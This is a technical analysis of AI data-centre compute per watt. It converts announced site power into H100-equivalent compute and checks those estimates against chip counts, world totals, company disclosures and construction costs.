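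In 16-bit format, Nvidia's main chips improved more slowly than that. Blablová and Rahman's figures, in 10^12 FLOP/s per watt of TDP, are 0.42 for the V100 (2017), 0.78 for the A100 (2020), 1.41 for the H100 (2022) and 2.25 for the B200 (2024). This is an increase by a factor of 5.4 in seven years, or 27 percent a year.

Much of the remaining gain came from using shorter numbers. The V100's best rate for AI training was in 16-bit format, while the GB200 reaches about 4.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt in 8-bit format. If the change of format is included, efficiency grew tenfold in seven years, or 39 percent a year. Developers can't repeat this gain indefinitely, because each halving of the number of bits reduces precision.

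The figures for IT power give a similar rate. IT watts per H100e fell from 1,419 for the H100, which began shipping in 2022, to about 410 for Vera Rubin in 2026. That is a 3.5-fold improvement in four years, or 37 percent a year.

Chip prices provide a rough check on growth in performance per watt. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of chips per watt has barely changed over time. If both are right, performance per watt of chip power must have grown at about the same rate as performance per dollar.

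This growth comes in steps. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. Assuming steady growth of 40 percent a year will overestimate the compute of a site that opened just before a new chip generation and may underestimate the compute of one that opened just after.

### What the record-holding sites imply

A second measure of the trend comes from whole sites, using the 10-month doubling of Epoch AI's power record and the 7-month doubling of Epoch AI's compute record. Compute per watt follows from the two:

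- Power grows by 2^(12/10), or 2.30 times a year
- Compute grows by 2^(12/7), or 3.28 times a year
- Compute per watt grows by 3.28 ÷ 2.30, or 1.43 times a year
- Its doubling time is 1 ÷ (1/7 − 1/10), or about 23 months

On a logarithmic scale, 70 percent of the growth in record compute comes from larger power supplies and 30 percent from more efficient hardware.

The implied 43 percent a year is close to the estimates for chips, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the ratio between the two records partly reproduces the chip data. For most sites, Epoch AI calculates compute from power, using the known efficiency of the chips it thinks are there.

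The sample is also small, with about ten records for compute and six for power. In two of the six power records, Amazon's New Carlisle site broke its own record. The two series also don't include all the same sites, since Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus each held the compute record but never the power record.

Revising a single estimate can change the result noticeably. The compute series starts in August 2024 with Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, at 80,000 H100e, an estimate Epoch AI has since raised to 101,000. With the higher figure, Colossus 1 would have first set a record in February 2025, when it reached 200,000, rather than a few weeks after Papillion, when it had 100,000. Refitting the published records with this change lowers compute growth from a factor of 3.3 to about 3.0 a year, and the implied gain in compute per watt from 43 to about 30 percent.

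Epoch AI tested how much errors in its estimates could shift the trends in compute and power. In its simulations, compute grew by a factor of 2.3 to 5.1 a year and power by a factor of 1.5 to 2.9. If compute grew at its lowest rate and power at its highest, efficiency would have fallen by a fifth each year, and in the reverse case it would have more than tripled. Neither is likely, because the two series share many sites and errors, but the records alone are too imprecise to show whether efficiency grew by 30 or 50 percent a year.

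Power may also grow more slowly in the future. The three sites that Epoch AI expects to set power records in 2028 would have only about half the power that the trend predicts, which Epoch AI treats as weak evidence of a slowdown. However, it expects compute to return to the compute trend around the start of 2028, when Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should reach 3.7 million H100e on 1,676 megawatts of IT power. The site would then use about 450 watts per H100e, close to the Vera Rubin figure. If it opened with older chips, its compute would fall far short of 3.7 million H100e even if the power arrived on schedule.

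### How sites differ

The table below gives Epoch AI's estimates for six sites, ordered from lowest to highest compute per watt. The first two rows use Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* and its page on Huawei Horinger, the two Colossus rows use its *Colossus 1* and *Colossus 2*, and the other two use its current list of the largest sites.

| Site and date | IT power | H100e | IT kW per H100e | Main chips | Basis of compute |
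|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Papillion, October 2026 | 237 MW | 101,000 | 2.3 | TPU v4, v5e and v5p | Modeled |
| Huawei Horinger, November 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 | Ascend 910B and 910C | Modeled |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 139 MW | 100,000 | 1.4 | H100 | Disclosed chip count |
| New Carlisle, late 2026 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.3 | Trainium | Mostly modeled |
| Colossus 2, January 2026 | 239 MW | 278,000 | 0.86 | GB200 | Disclosed chip count |
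| Stargate Abilene, late 2026 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 | GB200 | Partly disclosed |

Papillion ranks last because its chips are old. Epoch AI estimates that the site's first building, which opened by January 2023, has 21,000 H100e on 79 megawatts, or 3.8 kilowatts per H100e. The two later buildings add 80,000 H100e at about 2.0 kilowatts each. Before the revision, the estimate for the whole site was 3.0 kilowatts per H100e. The revision raised the compute estimate by a quarter and left the power estimate unchanged, so the error lay entirely in the assumptions about chips.

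Horinger's compute per watt depends more on who made its chips, Huawei, than on the site's age. The site opened in 2025, but Huawei's suppliers can't make transistors as small as those in Nvidia's chips because US export controls deny them the most advanced equipment. Blablová and Rahman put the Ascend 910B at 0.94 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt of TDP in 16-bit format. Nvidia's H100 delivers 1.5 times as much per watt, and Colossus 1 also has 1.5 times as much compute per IT watt as Horinger.

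Newer Huawei chips may not close this gap. Epoch AI expects a later building at Horinger to open in 2028 with about 76,000 Ascend 950 chips, adding 135 megawatts and 37,000 H100e. That would be 3.6 kilowatts per H100e, worse than the older buildings. Epoch AI explains that Huawei gave the Ascend 950 smaller computing dies than the 910C, probably because a smaller die is less likely to have a defect. The projected power is also high, at nearly 1,800 watts per chip, so Epoch AI may have overestimated the building's power or underestimated its number of chips.

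Colossus 1 held only H100s in September 2024, and its owner disclosed how many, but its power is less certain. Epoch AI's estimate stays at 1.39 to 1.40 kilowatts per chip as the site grows from 25,000 to 200,000 chips, so Epoch AI probably calculated the power from the chip count. If so, the 1.4 kilowatts per chip mainly reflects the overheads Epoch AI assumed and cannot be used to check them.

In July 2025 the owner of Colossus 1 added 30,000 GB200 GPUs, which contributed 76,000 H100e on 62 megawatts, or 0.82 kilowatts per H100e. The site's average fell only from 1.39 to 1.23 kilowatts per H100e, because most of its chips were still H100s. A large site built up over several years can therefore have much lower performance per watt than the newest hardware.

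The figures for Colossus 2 are based on a stock-market filing by SpaceX, which describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s with 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI interprets this as server power and adds 14 percent for other IT equipment. The second cluster has 110,000 GB300s and 220 megawatts. This works out to 0.90 kilowatts per H100e, compared with 0.86 for the first cluster, so the newer chips lowered the site's 8-bit compute per watt, as expected from their ratings.

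Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for the whole of Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100e. This puts the site ahead of New Carlisle in power as well as in compute. If New Carlisle had the same compute per watt as Colossus 2, it would have about 1.23 million H100e instead of 818,000.

### Inferring the chips from the owner and date

Epoch AI infers a site's chips from its owner and opening date, using its separate estimates of which companies own which chips and assuming that a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. It assumes a mix of the TPU v6e and v7 for a Google site that opened in early 2026, and Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025.

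The chip type then determines both the number of chips and their speed. For a site with 100 megawatts of IT power and GB200s, the calculation is:

- Chips = 100 MW ÷ (1,200 W × 1.53 × 1.14) = about 47,800
- Compute = 47,800 × 2.53 H100e = about 121,000 H100e

The multipliers 1.53 and 1.14 are Epoch AI's server and IT overheads. If the site contained H100s instead, it would hold about 70,000 of them. Assuming the wrong chip generation would make the estimate 1.7 times too high, a larger error than Epoch AI usually expects in the power figure.

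Timing is one source of error, since a company's mix of chips can change quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the number of Google TPUs made with Broadcom that were shipped rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total compute doubled, so the average chip was about 20 percent faster than those shipped a quarter earlier. A building that took two quarters to fill instead of one could hold noticeably slower chips than the method assumes. The error in compute per watt would be smaller if the faster chips also use more power.

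A company's average performance per watt can also be wrong for a particular building, even when it is right for the company, because an owner may put its newest chips in one site for training and leave older ones elsewhere. These errors partly cancel in a company's total, but not in a ranking of sites.

The method also risks circular reasoning. Epoch AI estimates SpaceXAI's chip holdings from the company's data centers, and it estimates Amazon's partly the same way. Using those holdings to infer what the same data centers contain would add no information, so Epoch AI uses only the ownership data that comes from other sources.

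### New chips on the same power supply

An owner can raise a site's compute without adding power by replacing its chips with newer ones, which do more per watt. Epoch AI doesn't assume any such replacement in its projection for Google's site in Omaha, where compute rises from 199,000 to 904,000 H100e by July 2028 while IT power rises only from 237 to 395 megawatts. The increase comes from two new buildings with the same power as the older ones and much faster hardware.

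| Building | Opening | IT power | H100e added | IT kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 1.98 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 1.65 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 0.71 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 0.26 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 0.20 |

The last two rows are speculative. Google had cleared the land by May 2026 but had not started either building. Epoch AI names no chip newer than the TPU v7 for the site and does not say which chips would fill the new buildings. For these rows to be right, compute per watt would have to rise 3.6-fold in the 25 months between the third building and the fifth. At 40 percent a year it would only double, and the fifth building would have about 220,000 H100e instead of 401,000.

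The data behind Epoch AI's record of single-site compute project that Omaha will reach 320,000 H100e by July 2027, apparently with the same five buildings. Epoch AI's newer projection delays the last building by a year and nearly triples the total. Part of the increase comes from existing buildings, as Epoch AI raised its estimate for the first two from 65,000 to 88,000 H100e. Most of it comes from the two future buildings, where a later opening date allows for newer chips.

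The table still shows how much compute a site could gain by replacing its chips. If Google filled Building 1 with the same chips as Building 3, the building's compute would rise from 40,000 to 111,000 H100e on the same 79 megawatts. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power could replace about 70,000 Nvidia H100s with 28,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, which would provide 246,000 H100e, 3.5 times as much compute.

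A swap like this requires changes to the building. Vera Rubin racks need liquid cooling and draw far more power per rack than H100 servers, so an older hall might not have the pipes or cables for them. Meta's air-assisted cooling racks are one way to deal with the lack of pipes.

Outsiders could easily miss a chip replacement, because neither the grid connection nor the building has to grow. New cooling equipment may or may not mean new chips. The owner of Colossus 1 replaced its air-cooled chillers with cooling towers between September 2025 and February 2026, but Epoch AI's estimate of the chips inside did not change. For an older site, the power figure should be accompanied by the dates of both the chips and the building.

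### Why peak speed is not useful output

No chip runs at its rated peak speed for long. Blablová and Rahman cite tests in which the H100 reached 700 to 750 × 10^12 FLOP/s on large 16-bit matrix multiplications, about 70 to 75 percent of its rating. These multiplications are a nearly ideal workload, so utilization (the share of peak speed a chip achieves) is lower in a full training run.

Memory bandwidth limits many tasks more than arithmetic speed does. A GB200 can read 8 × 10^12 bytes per second from memory, so it must perform 625 operations per byte read to reach its 8-bit peak. Vera Rubin must perform about 910. A model generating text rereads its weights at each step and does comparatively little arithmetic with them, which leaves much of the chip's computing capacity idle.

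Memory bandwidth per watt is a better measure for generating text. It is about 2.3 gigabytes per second per IT watt for the H100, 3.8 for the GB200 and 5.3 for Vera Rubin. From the H100 to Vera Rubin, it rises 2.3-fold, while peak 8-bit speed per watt rises 3.5-fold. One version of Huawei's Ascend 950 has half the H100's 8-bit speed but slightly more memory bandwidth, so H100e understates its value for generating text.

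The connections between chips can raise output without changing their peak FLOP/s. Many large models are divided into "experts", only a few of which are active at a time, and operators spread these experts over dozens of chips. SemiAnalysis explains that the 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack can exchange data without using the slower network between racks. Huawei uses the same approach to compensate for slower chips, linking 384 of them across 16 racks in its CloudMatrix system.

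Nvidia's claims for Vera Rubin show how far output and peak speed can diverge. In 8-bit arithmetic, Vera Rubin has about twice the GB200's peak speed per IT watt. Nvidia projects that it will train a certain kind of large model with a quarter as many GPUs, or 2.3 times the training speed per IT watt. For inference, it claims up to 10 times as many tokens (units of text) per megawatt. Both claims are Nvidia's own projections, and the inference figure is a maximum for a single model, but a site's inference output could grow several times faster than its H100e count suggests.

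Software affects how much of a chip's peak performance a developer can reach. Nvidia's programming tools, CUDA, date from 2007, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, from 2019. Blablová and Rahman report that developers find CANN unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to lag Nvidia's by more in practice than H100e figures suggest.

Measurements of the difference are scarce and hard to interpret. Blablová and Rahman write that, according to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the Ascend 910C reached about 60 percent of the H100's performance. They apply this percentage to the H100's rated speed and get 593 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the 910C. That is about 80 percent of the 910C's rating, which would mean the 910C runs closer to its rated speed than the H100 does. If DeepSeek was comparing speeds achieved in practice, the 910C would reach 60 percent of the H100's 700 to 750 × 10^12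 FLOP/s, which is only 420 to 450 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 56 to 60 percent of the 910C's rating.

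## A one-gigawatt announcement converted and tested against chip counts

Suppose a developer announces a one-gigawatt AI campus, and the gigawatt is facility power. The developer isn't one of the largest cloud companies, so the default peak PUE is 1.4. The campus will hold only AI servers, all with GB200s rated at 2.093 kilowatts of IT power per GPU.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
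| IT power | 1,000 MW ÷ 1.4 | 714 MW |
| Accelerators | 714 MW ÷ 2.093 kW | about 341,000 |
| Peak compute | 341,000 × 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s | about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
| In H100-equivalents | 1.7 × 10^21 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) | about 862,000 H100e |

The next table repeats the calculation for other chips, and for a gigawatt of IT power instead of facility power. The Trainium2 row uses Amazon's default peak PUE of 1.2. Its figure of 871 watts per chip comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which describes how the organization estimates the compute of the largest AI developers.

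| Chip | IT watts each | Chips per GW of facility power | H100e per GW of facility power | H100e per GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,453 W | 491,000 | 0.49 million | 0.69 million |
| Trainium2 | 871 W (est.) | 957,000 | 0.63 million | 0.75 million |
| GB200 | 2,093 W | 341,000 | 0.86 million | 1.21 million |
| Vera Rubin | 3,590 W (est.) | 199,000 | 1.76 million | 2.46 million |

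The H100 figure is Nvidia's server rating multiplied by Epoch AI's IT overhead of 1.14. Using the 1,419 watts from Nvidia's list of cluster components instead would raise the count to 503,000.

The lowest and highest results for "1 GW" differ by a factor of five. Most of that difference comes from which chip is assumed, and a factor of 1.4 comes from whether the gigawatt means facility power or IT power. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that a campus the developer Hut 8 is building in Louisiana for Anthropic will draw 330 megawatts to deliver 245 megawatts of usable compute. If "usable compute" means IT power, the ratio is 1.35, which supports the default of 1.4. Dividing 330 megawatts by 1.4 gives 236 megawatts, 4 percent too low.

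### Adding a probability and a date

These results describe a finished campus. For an announcement, the analyst also has to choose a date and estimate how much of the campus will be running by then. Suppose the developer plans two phases of 500 megawatts each, and the analyst estimates a 30 percent chance that neither phase has running chips at the end of 2028, a 40 percent chance that only one does, and a 30 percent chance that both do. The expected running capacity is 500 megawatts.

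The date also affects the choice of chip. A hall that opens in 2028 is more likely to hold Vera Rubin GPUs, or something newer, than GB200s. With Vera Rubin, the three outcomes are zero, 0.88 million and 1.76 million H100e, and their average is 0.88 million.

That is almost the same as the 0.86 million for a complete campus of GB200s, but only because the two corrections cancel. Half the power is likely to be missing, and the newer chips do twice as much per watt. Allowing for the delay but keeping the GB200s would give 0.43 million, while updating the chips but assuming full completion would give 1.76 million.

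Even the customer may not know which chips a planned building will hold. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) quotes Anthropic's strategy to "secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so a building it leases today could hold any of them.

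### An error budget

An error budget assigns a range to each step and combines the ranges. Here a factor of 1.15 means a 90 percent chance that the true value lies between the estimate divided by 1.15 and the estimate multiplied by 1.15. The steps multiply, so their logarithms add. If the errors are independent, the combined factor F follows from the individual factors f:

- ln F = √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + … ]

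The budget below is for a finished campus whose owner has stated its facility power and that it uses GB200 chips. The factors are judgments rather than measurements.

| Step | Factor | (ln f)² | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 1.10 | 0.009 | Rounding and reserved capacity |
| Peak PUE | 1.15 | 0.020 | Covers values from 1.22 to 1.61 |
| AI share | 1.05 | 0.002 | Campus built for AI |
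| IT watts per accelerator | 1.15 | 0.020 | Lower end is close to Meta's 1.81 kW |
| FLOP/s per accelerator | 1.00 | 0 | Known from the data sheet |
| Combined | 1.25 | 0.051 | |

An uncertainty factor of 1.25 puts the one-gigawatt campus between 0.69 and 1.08 million H100e. Multiplying the individual factors gives 1.53, which would apply only if every step were wrong by its full range in the same direction.

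Less information widens the range, and it also changes which step matters most:

| What the analyst has | Combined factor | Largest source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated facility power, known chip | 1.25 | Peak PUE and IT watts, equally |
| Stated power of unclear type, known chip | 1.46 | IT or facility power |
| IT power estimated from images, known chip | 1.58 | IT power |
| Stated facility power, unknown chip | 1.78 | Chip |
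| IT power estimated from images, unknown chip | 2.01 | Chip |

The rows with an unknown chip include an additional factor of 1.7 for uncertainty, which is the difference in compute between the H100 and the GB200 at the same power. For a stated gigawatt, this accounts for 85 percent of the total uncertainty, measured in squared logarithms. The rows with images start from Epoch AI's judgment that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are correct to within a factor of 1.4. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the equivalent 90 percent range is a factor of about 1.54.

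Epoch AI publishes the range of each input to its model of OpenAI's compute and the result of a full simulation, so we can use the model to check the formula. The inputs include the meaning of OpenAI's power figure, its accuracy, the IT overhead and the mix of chip generations. Combining the published ranges with the formula gives a factor of 1.38, and the simulation gives 1.32. The formula's result is slightly wide because it treats the meaning of the power figure as a smooth range rather than a 90 percent chance of one meaning and a 10 percent chance of another.

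Averaging over ten similar campuses would lower the combined factor only from 1.25 to 1.22, because an error in the assumed peak PUE or watts per GPU affects all ten.

The chance of completion doesn't fit into this budget, because a project that never opens has zero compute, and zero has no logarithm. It is better to list the completion outcomes separately, as in the two-phase example, and apply the error factor to each outcome that has any chips.

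### Sites with reported chip counts

Each test below divides a site's power figure by the rated IT watts per chip for the chips known to be there, then compares the result with the number of GPUs the company has reported or planned. Where the type of power is unclear, the table shows results for both interpretations.

| Site and power figure | Read as | Predicted GPUs | Reported GPUs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
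| Colossus 1, 300 MW | IT power | 195,000 | 230,000 | −15% |
| Colossus 1, 300 MW | Facility power | 139,000 | 230,000 | −39% |
| Colossus 1 and 2, 1.0 GW | IT power | 547,000 | 450,000 | +22% |
| Colossus 1 and 2, 1.0 GW | Facility power | 391,000 | 450,000 | −13% |
| Abilene, 618 MW in six buildings | IT power | 295,000 | 300,000 (planned) | −2% |
| Abilene, 1.2 GW in eight buildings | Facility power | 410,000 | 400,000 (planned) | +2% |
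| Meta's GB200 cluster, 150 MW | IT power | 72,000 | 83,000 | −14% |

Epoch AI's power estimate for Colossus 1 probably comes from the chip count, so the table instead uses the 300 megawatts given in *Anthropic's S-1*. This is a summary of Anthropic's contracts, including its rental of all of Colossus 1, published by the investor site Augment. At their rated power, Colossus 1's 200,000 H100-class GPUs and 30,000 GB200s would need about 353 megawatts of IT power. Using the measured peak for H100 servers and Meta's power budget for GB200s, they would need 302 megawatts. Because the 300-megawatt figure is rounded, the closeness of the match may be partly chance, but it suggests that the figure refers to IT power and that the ratings overstate the chips' power use at Colossus 1.

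Epoch AI cites SpaceX's statement that its two Colossus sites together had 1.0 gigawatt of "nameplate compute capacity" at the end of March 2026. This figure fits facility power better than IT power. The sites' 450,000 GPUs have a rated IT power of about 822 megawatts, so a peak PUE of 1.22 would account for the gigawatt. The gigawatt could also include equipment for GPUs that were not yet running. SpaceX's power figures may not all measure the same thing, since its 210 megawatts for one Colossus 2 cluster seem to cover servers alone.

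The conversion is most accurate at Abilene, with errors of 2 percent. The power and the chip count come from different companies, Oracle and Crusoe, but both probably planned the buildings around the same Nvidia ratings, so the comparison is better evidence for the arithmetic than for the ratings. At Meta's cluster, the power limits account for most of the 14 percent shortfall.

All of these tests use the correct chip, and the error can be much larger when the analyst doesn't know which chip a site uses. In October 2025, Amazon's New Carlisle site had an estimated 399 megawatts of IT power and about 500,000 Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 328,000 H100e. An analyst who assumed the site used GB200s would have predicted 482,000 H100e, which is 47 percent too many.

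Some apparent confirmations are circular. Epoch AI lists 160,000 H100e at CoreWeave's Helios site for June 2026. Dividing the site's 133 megawatts of IT power by 2.093 kilowatts and multiplying by 2.53 also gives about 160,000. Epoch AI almost certainly did the same calculation.

### Tests against world totals

In January 2026, The Decoder reported Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI chips totaled over 15 million H100e, with a combined power of over 10 gigawatts. These figures imply 667 watts per H100e, less than the TDP of a single H100. The result is low because the 10 gigawatts exclude server and data-center overhead, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains. An analyst who mistook the 10 gigawatts for facility power would predict only 8.6 million H100e if all the chips were GB200s, or 4.9 million if they were all H100s.

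Epoch AI has since published larger totals for the end of 2025. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that manufacturers had sold chips totaling 20 million H100e, and Epoch AI puts the facility power needed for all chips sold by then at about 30 gigawatts. That is 1,500 watts per H100e, between the 1,160 watts for GB200s and the 2,030 watts for H100s at a peak PUE of 1.4. At those rates, 30 gigawatts would power 26 million H100e if all the chips were GB200s and 15 million if all were H100s. The estimate of 20 million falls between the two, as expected for a mixed stock.

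Not all of those chips were running. Assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and operation, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were in use, which would need roughly 24 gigawatts. Comparing chips sold with power already energized would therefore make the power look about a fifth too small.

Epoch AI's more recent site database lists 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power. The five largest average about 1,100 H100e per megawatt of IT power, and at that rate all 99 would have about 17 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46 percent of the world total, which would then be about 37 million. The 90 percent interval for coverage is 30 to 79 percent, so the world total could range from 22 to 57 million. These totals are probably somewhat high, because many of the smaller sites have older chips than the top five.

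If the missing sites have a similar mix of chips, the implied world total for facility power is about 44 gigawatts, with a range of 26 to 68. Both totals are well above those for the end of 2025, as expected after a year of fast growth, but the ranges are too wide to confirm more than that.

### What the site count and the chip count share

The implied total of 37 million is not an independent check on chip sales. Epoch AI calculates its site database's coverage by comparing the sites with its chip-sales total, so dividing the sites' total by that coverage mostly recovers the sales figure. If the sales estimate were 30 percent too high, the estimated coverage would be too low and the implied total would be about 30 percent too high.

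Both methods also use the same data-sheet speeds to convert chips to H100e, so any error in a chip's speed would cancel when the results are compared. The same applies to power overheads, because the 2.5 multiplier for all chips sold and the default multipliers for individual sites both come mainly from the GB200 NVL72.

Epoch AI's data-center estimates also depend on its chip sales data, because it fills in unknown hardware from ownership estimates that rely on those data. In turn, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* bases its estimate of Trainium sales largely on two Amazon sites built for Anthropic. Epoch AI puts these sites at 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026 and guesses that they hold about half of all deployed Trainium2 chips.

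That guess implies about 2.6 million Trainium2 chips, but Epoch AI also reports that Amazon said it had deployed 1.4 million in total by early 2026. If Amazon's number is right, either the two sites held fewer chips than assumed or they held nearly all of Amazon's chips. The difference of 1.2 million chips matters for estimates of Amazon's compute but hardly affects the world total, since it equals about 0.8 million H100e, or 4 percent of the 20 million sold.

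Nvidia's share of the total depends much less on power. Epoch AI derives it from chip prices, the product mix and Nvidia's reported revenue, which included $111 billion from computing products in the nine months to October 2025. Nvidia has also disclosed shipments of its main chip generations, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Nvidia accounted for over 13 million of the 20 million H100e, so an error of a factor of two in the world total is unlikely. Epoch AI gives most of its sales estimates a range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

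A better test would add up measured power at sites with disclosed chip counts, without using the sales data. Too few owners disclose both numbers for this test to cover much of the world.

### Companies that publish gigawatts

OpenAI is the only leading AI developer that has directly disclosed its total compute in gigawatts over several years (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). The table converts power figures for OpenAI and two other companies into compute, assuming the figures measure IT power. The last column instead estimates compute by dividing annualized spending or revenue by the price of renting one H100e for a year.

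| Company and date | Power | If all H100s | If all GB200s | Epoch AI's estimate | Estimate from money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2023 | 0.2 GW | 0.14 million | not yet sold | 0.10 million | no figure |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 0.6 GW | 0.41 million | 0.72 million | 0.38 million | 0.51 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.31 million | 2.29 million | 1.74 million | 1.64 million |
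| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.4 GW | 0.96 million | 1.69 million | 1.19 million | 0.68 million |
| CoreWeave, third quarter of 2026 | 1.6 GW | 1.10 million | 1.93 million | no figure | 1.25 million |

The first two OpenAI estimates are lower than the values in the H100 column because the company also used the older A100. By the end of 2025, its fleet was a mix of H100-class chips and Blackwells. Rounding alone could make the 0.2-gigawatt figure wrong by up to 25% in either direction, but it hardly affects the 1.9-gigawatt figure.

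Epoch AI itself made the money estimate for OpenAI, which is the most useful check in the table because it doesn't involve watts. It converts OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion into 1.64 million H100e, within 6 percent of the power estimate. This suggests that OpenAI's gigawatts don't refer to facility power, which would give just over 1 million, but it isn't conclusive because the money estimate's 90 percent range goes down to 1.14 million. For the end of 2024, the money estimate is 32 percent higher than the power estimate, though the two ranges overlap.

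The Anthropic figures conflict more. The 1.4-gigawatt figure comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. That figure would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing in 2025. Applying that percentage to the spending-based estimate for OpenAI gives 0.68 million H100e, below Epoch AI's range of 0.84 to 1.72 million.

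Known chip counts suggest that the higher estimate is closer. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, Amazon was supplying Anthropic with Trainium chips equal to 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at just two sites. The lower estimate would therefore leave little or nothing for the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic also rented. More likely, Anthropic paid less per H100e than OpenAI did, or added much of its capacity late in the year. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using over a million Trainium2 chips, equal to about 0.66 million H100e. Epoch AI's model implies about 820,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, which is plausible for a fleet that was still growing.

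The assumed chip type affects a compute estimate less for a company like Anthropic than for a single building. When Epoch AI raised the assumed Trainium2 share of Anthropic's power from 20 to 80 percent, its estimate fell by only 15 percent, from 1.3 to 1.11 million H100e, because the rest of the fleet was a mix of old and new chips whose average compute per watt was not far above Trainium2's.

Anthropic's stock-market filing has been much less useful for this purpose, because the accounts of it by Global Data Center Hub and by Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, give commitments in dollars and no total in gigawatts. Press reports put Anthropic's contracted capacity at 15 gigawatts in October 2026. Better Data Center Project, in *How AI is powered* (2026), could match only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of this to specific sites.

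Converting all 15 gigawatts would give 13 million H100e if the figure is facility power for GB200s, and 37 million if it is IT power for Vera Rubin. Neither number describes installed compute. Parekh cites a projection that puts Anthropic at 5 gigawatts in 2026 and above 15 only in 2028.

CoreWeave's revenue allows another rough check. It was $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub, or $14.6 billion annualized. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, the price Epoch AI uses for Meta's long cloud contracts, this would pay for 1.25 million H100e. CoreWeave's active power averaged about 1.6 gigawatts during the quarter. With the same chip mix as OpenAI at the end of 2025, that much power would run 1.47 million H100e if active power means IT power and 1.05 million if it means facility power.

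The revenue estimate falls between the two and doesn't show which is more accurate. It is pushed down because CoreWeave's newest chips had not yet earned a full quarter's revenue, and pushed up because it includes income from storage and other services. Converting CoreWeave's contracted power of over 4.6 gigawatts would have given almost three times as many chips as converting its active power.

### Cost as a further check

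At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the example campus would cost about $27 billion, including $18.6 billion for computing equipment. The equipment comes to about $54,000 per GB200, including the chip's share of the server and network.

Cost figures, like power figures, depend on which equipment's power is counted. Epoch AI's November 2025 figure of $44 billion was per gigawatt of server power. Dividing it by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The cost has therefore barely changed since then, and most of the apparent 14 percent fall comes from the difference in definition.

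Estimates from other sources differ more. Parekh puts the typical investment at $50 billion or more per gigawatt of data center capacity, compared with Epoch AI's roughly $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Cost is therefore too imprecise to show whether a gigawatt is IT or facility power, but it can still reveal larger mistakes. For example, $9 billion for a one-gigawatt campus would cover the land, buildings and utility works, but someone else would still have to buy the chips.

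Colossus 1 shows how rough the check is. Epoch AI puts 2024 capital spending on the site at $6 billion. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would buy 158 megawatts of IT power, enough for about 109,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that about 167,000 were running at the end of 2024. The owner may have paid for some of the chips in 2025, or paid less per watt than Epoch AI assumes.

The check works only for capital spending. Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed $542 billion to $567 billion to future computing and infrastructure, but those commitments include years of rent, electricity and suppliers' profits, and some of the contracts run for up to 20 years. Dividing the total by $38 billion per gigawatt gives 14 to 15 gigawatts, which is close to the reported 15 only by coincidence.

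Cost also can't identify the type of chip, which is the largest uncertainty in the budget. Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for every chip generation, so a gigawatt of H100s and a gigawatt of Vera Rubin GPUs would have the same estimated cost, although the Vera Rubin GPUs provide about 3.6 times as much compute.
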